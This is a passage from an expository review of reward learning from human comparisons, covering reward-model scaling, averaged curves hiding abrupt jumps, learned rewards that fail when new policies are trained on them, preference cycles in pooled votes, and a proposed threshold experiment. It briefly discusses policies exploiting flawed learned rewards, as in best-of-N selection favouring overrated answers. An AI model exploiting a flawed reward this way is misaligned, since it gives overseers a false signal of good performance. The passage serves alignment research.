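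Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data size most directly. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Choosing from more answers helps at first but can eventually favour answers the reward model overrates, so the curve shows the highest average gold score reached with each reward model.

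For M comparisons, this peak closely follows a + b√(ln M), where a and b are constants. Across ten versions of the smallest model, each trained on roughly twice as many comparisons as the last, the formula explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A straight line in ln M explains 99.0% and fits slightly better when the labels are noisy, so the exact shape is uncertain. The peak rises slowly either way, and by the formula, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion. The close fit leaves little room for a large jump in this average.

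The theory behind the formula doesn't show whether learning a rule involves a threshold, because it contains no underlying rule to learn. It treats each answer's reward as an independent random number, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. The √(ln M) comes from picking the best of a growing number of random scores.

The one abrupt change comes from a much larger dataset. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of forum answers, labelled by readers' votes. On tests of spotting deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data. On tests with objectively correct answers, only the largest model improved consistently. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon levelled off or rose.

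In the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million pairs, just as the gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model discovering a better way to represent preferences. The drop could reflect a threshold in the amount of data, but one run can't establish that, because the model saw each pair only once and so the amount of data and the number of training steps rose together. With 10,000 pairs per step, the drop came around step 1,260 of 1,500. If the amount of data caused the drop, models trained to convergence on 12 million and 13 million pairs should differ sharply, and the drop should recur at about the same point when the pairs come in a different order.

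### What a smooth curve can hide

Accuracy depends on the test pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines it as the share of pairs that the learned reward ranks in the same order as the true one, under a test distribution that may differ from the training distribution. When the two distributions are alike, a learner can have high accuracy despite a large gap in what it knows. For example, if nearly every flat has a lift, it can rank most pairs correctly without knowing whether the tenant cares about lifts. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the test prompts were new, but the same language model wrote the training and test answers.

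Averaging can also turn many jumps into a smooth curve. Suppose an objective has 300 parts, and the learner masters each one abruptly, gaining 0.1 percentage points of accuracy each time. If the jumps are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1,000 and a million comparisons, accuracy rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in data. This is a straight line on the usual logarithmic axis, much like the measured curves. A test with 10,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it couldn't detect any single jump.

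In the forum data, average accuracy hides two different patterns of learning. Wang and colleagues separated pairs in which readers preferred the longer answer from those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group was already 82% very early in training and then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model quickly learned that readers usually prefer longer answers, and most of its later improvement was on the exceptions.

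Counting the remaining candidates would avoid these problems, but a neural network has no fixed list of candidates to count. Its weights are continuous, and different weights can produce the same scores. The size of the consistent set therefore depends on which rewards are assumed to be equally likely. Retraining the network many times samples only the rewards that training tends to reach.

Small samples suggest that reward models with similar accuracy can still assign different rewards. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the benchmark scores of five reward models trained with different random seeds varied by only about 0.011. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and found that their scores for the same answer had a variance of 3 to 14. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising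 one answer's score by 2 turns an even choice into an 88% preference for that answer.

The two experiments used different models and data, so the contrast is only suggestive. Some of the variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers. Neither figure shows whether disagreement falls abruptly or gradually as comparisons accumulate.

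### Rewards that work for only one policy

A learned reward can train one policy successfully and then fail to train another. Christiano and colleagues introduced a method that trains a policy and a reward model together. The reward model learns from comparisons between clips of the policy's behaviour, and the policy learns from the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. They generated all the labels from a known reward, so they could check how well each policy really did.

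McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run, varying how long the first policy trained between rounds of feedback while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the first policy, but new policies trained on the resulting reward model performed worse. The researchers suspect that a well-trained first policy supplied mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad running to good.

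The other experiment used a grid with two rooms and rewarded the agent for staying in the inner one. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, and the reward model sometimes mistakenly gave places there a high score. Some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

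Held-out comparisons of the first policy's behaviour could easily miss these errors, because they mostly cover the same places as the training data. Accuracy on them could level off while the data still allow rewards that would make a new policy fail. The robot experiment also shows that the number of comparisons isn't enough to predict success, so any threshold would depend on which behaviour people compare.

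These were small simulated tasks, and the remedies that helped may not work for larger models. But earlier researchers had seen similar failures in Atari games, so the problem isn't confined to tasks this small.

### When people don't share one objective

Pooled answers from several people may not fit any single objective. Suppose three flatmates rank three flats from best to worst as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so no reward fits all three majorities. If a learner pools the flatmates' answers, its consistent set can become empty even though none of them makes a mistake.

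Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their scores. These differences must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons, but for the flatmates they add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1.

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) applied this test to Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can fit made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a share as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The effect is small, however, since the best set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after allowing for noise.

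Xing notes that combining votes across many prompts and people can by itself create cycles. One chatbot may be better at code and another at poetry, so the averages can be inconsistent even if every voter judges individual answers by the same reward. The result is evidence against a single score per chatbot, but a single score per answer might still fit.

Xing's explanation is that people notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but the flaw that separates B from C is obvious while A's advantages are hard to see. People might then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about each pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A, because B's large lead over C raises its score. More votes would only make the wrong order more certain. The Arena votes are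 consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue that richer features can make the inconsistency worse. A reward model with coarse features treats some answers as identical, so it can't represent every preference. Finer features separate those answers but can expose cycles of preferences that no score fits. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable loss exactly into a part due to coarse features and a part due to cycles. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, finer features reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

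However, finer features can't by themselves raise the lowest achievable total loss. A model that can distinguish two answers can still give them the same score, so it can reproduce any reward built on coarser features. With the flatmates' majorities, the lowest achievable loss is about 0.08 bits per comparison whether the model distinguishes all three flats or treats X and Z as identical. The finer features only move the loss from the first part to the second. Where the measured total rose, something else must have caused it, such as an imperfect fit or features that didn't strictly refine the coarser ones.

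*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that record how much annotators disagree, with about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each and several annotators per comparison. An even split can mean that the annotators have opposite preferences or that all are undecided. To tell these cases apart, a learner also needs data on which answers came from the same person. It could then estimate a separate objective for each person, but if 100 people had contributed equally to 40,000 answers, it would have only 400 answers for each objective.

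Even one person's way of answering can change. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people the true reward for a task and then trained them to compare clips in a particular way, such as by summed reward. A model that assumes this method predicted their answers better than it predicted those of untrained people. Two datasets of the same size and about the same objective can therefore support different conclusions, depending on the instructions people received.

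### An experiment that could detect a threshold

A good test needs an objective that the experimenter knows and can vary in size. For example, the objective could score an answer on n yes-or-no properties, such as whether it cites a source or includes an example, with each property counting for or against the answer. A program would label the comparisons, first without errors and then with Bradley–Terry noise. Another version would give the properties real-valued weights, for which the theory of ordinary comparisons predicts no final jump.

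The method needs to be checked against a known threshold. On random comparisons with weights of +1 or −1, message passing should jump to the true objective at about 1.493 answers per weight. If the experimenter's measurements missed that jump, a smooth result for a neural network would be little evidence against a threshold.

The number of comparisons should increase in steps of about 10% instead of doubling. Covering the range from 600 to 300,000 would take 66 sizes, though a coarse search followed by a fine one around the steepest part of the curve would need fewer. At each size, the experimenter would train perhaps 50 small models until their loss stopped falling. Some would share comparisons and differ only in their random seeds, while others would use fresh comparisons. If a jump moved when the learning rate changed but the data stayed the same, the training method would be at least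 partly responsible.

The main measurement would be how often two models rank the same pair in opposite orders, which is unaffected by harmless differences in scale and constants. Many test pairs should differ from the training pairs. Pairs whose two items differ in a single property would reveal a jump in one part of the objective, which an overall average could hide. Other pairs could come from new policies trained on the frozen rewards, and the true returns of those policies would show whether the remaining errors matter. The experimenter should also compare every model with the true objective, since all the models could make the same mistake.

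Retrained models may agree only because training always favours the same kind of candidate, so their agreement wouldn't prove that the data determine the objective. A stronger test is to train a model to fit every comparison while disagreeing with an earlier model as much as possible on the unusual pairs. If training finds such a model, the consistent set is still wide, but a failed search wouldn't prove that the set is narrow, because one may exist and be too hard to find.

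A single steep curve would not establish a sharp threshold. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with more properties and check that the share of models that recover the objective rises from 10% to 90% over a range of data that is narrower relative to the threshold. If the width of that range grew as the square root of the number of properties, as in Cover's count of random answers, going from 100 properties to 400 would halve the width as a fraction of the threshold. With 50 independently trained models per size, a measured share near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so locating the 10% and 90% points accurately would take more models.

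Nobody knows real people's true objectives, so the experimenter could measure how much the models disagree but not how wrong they are. The data would also need many answers from each person, so that the models could learn each person's objective separately.
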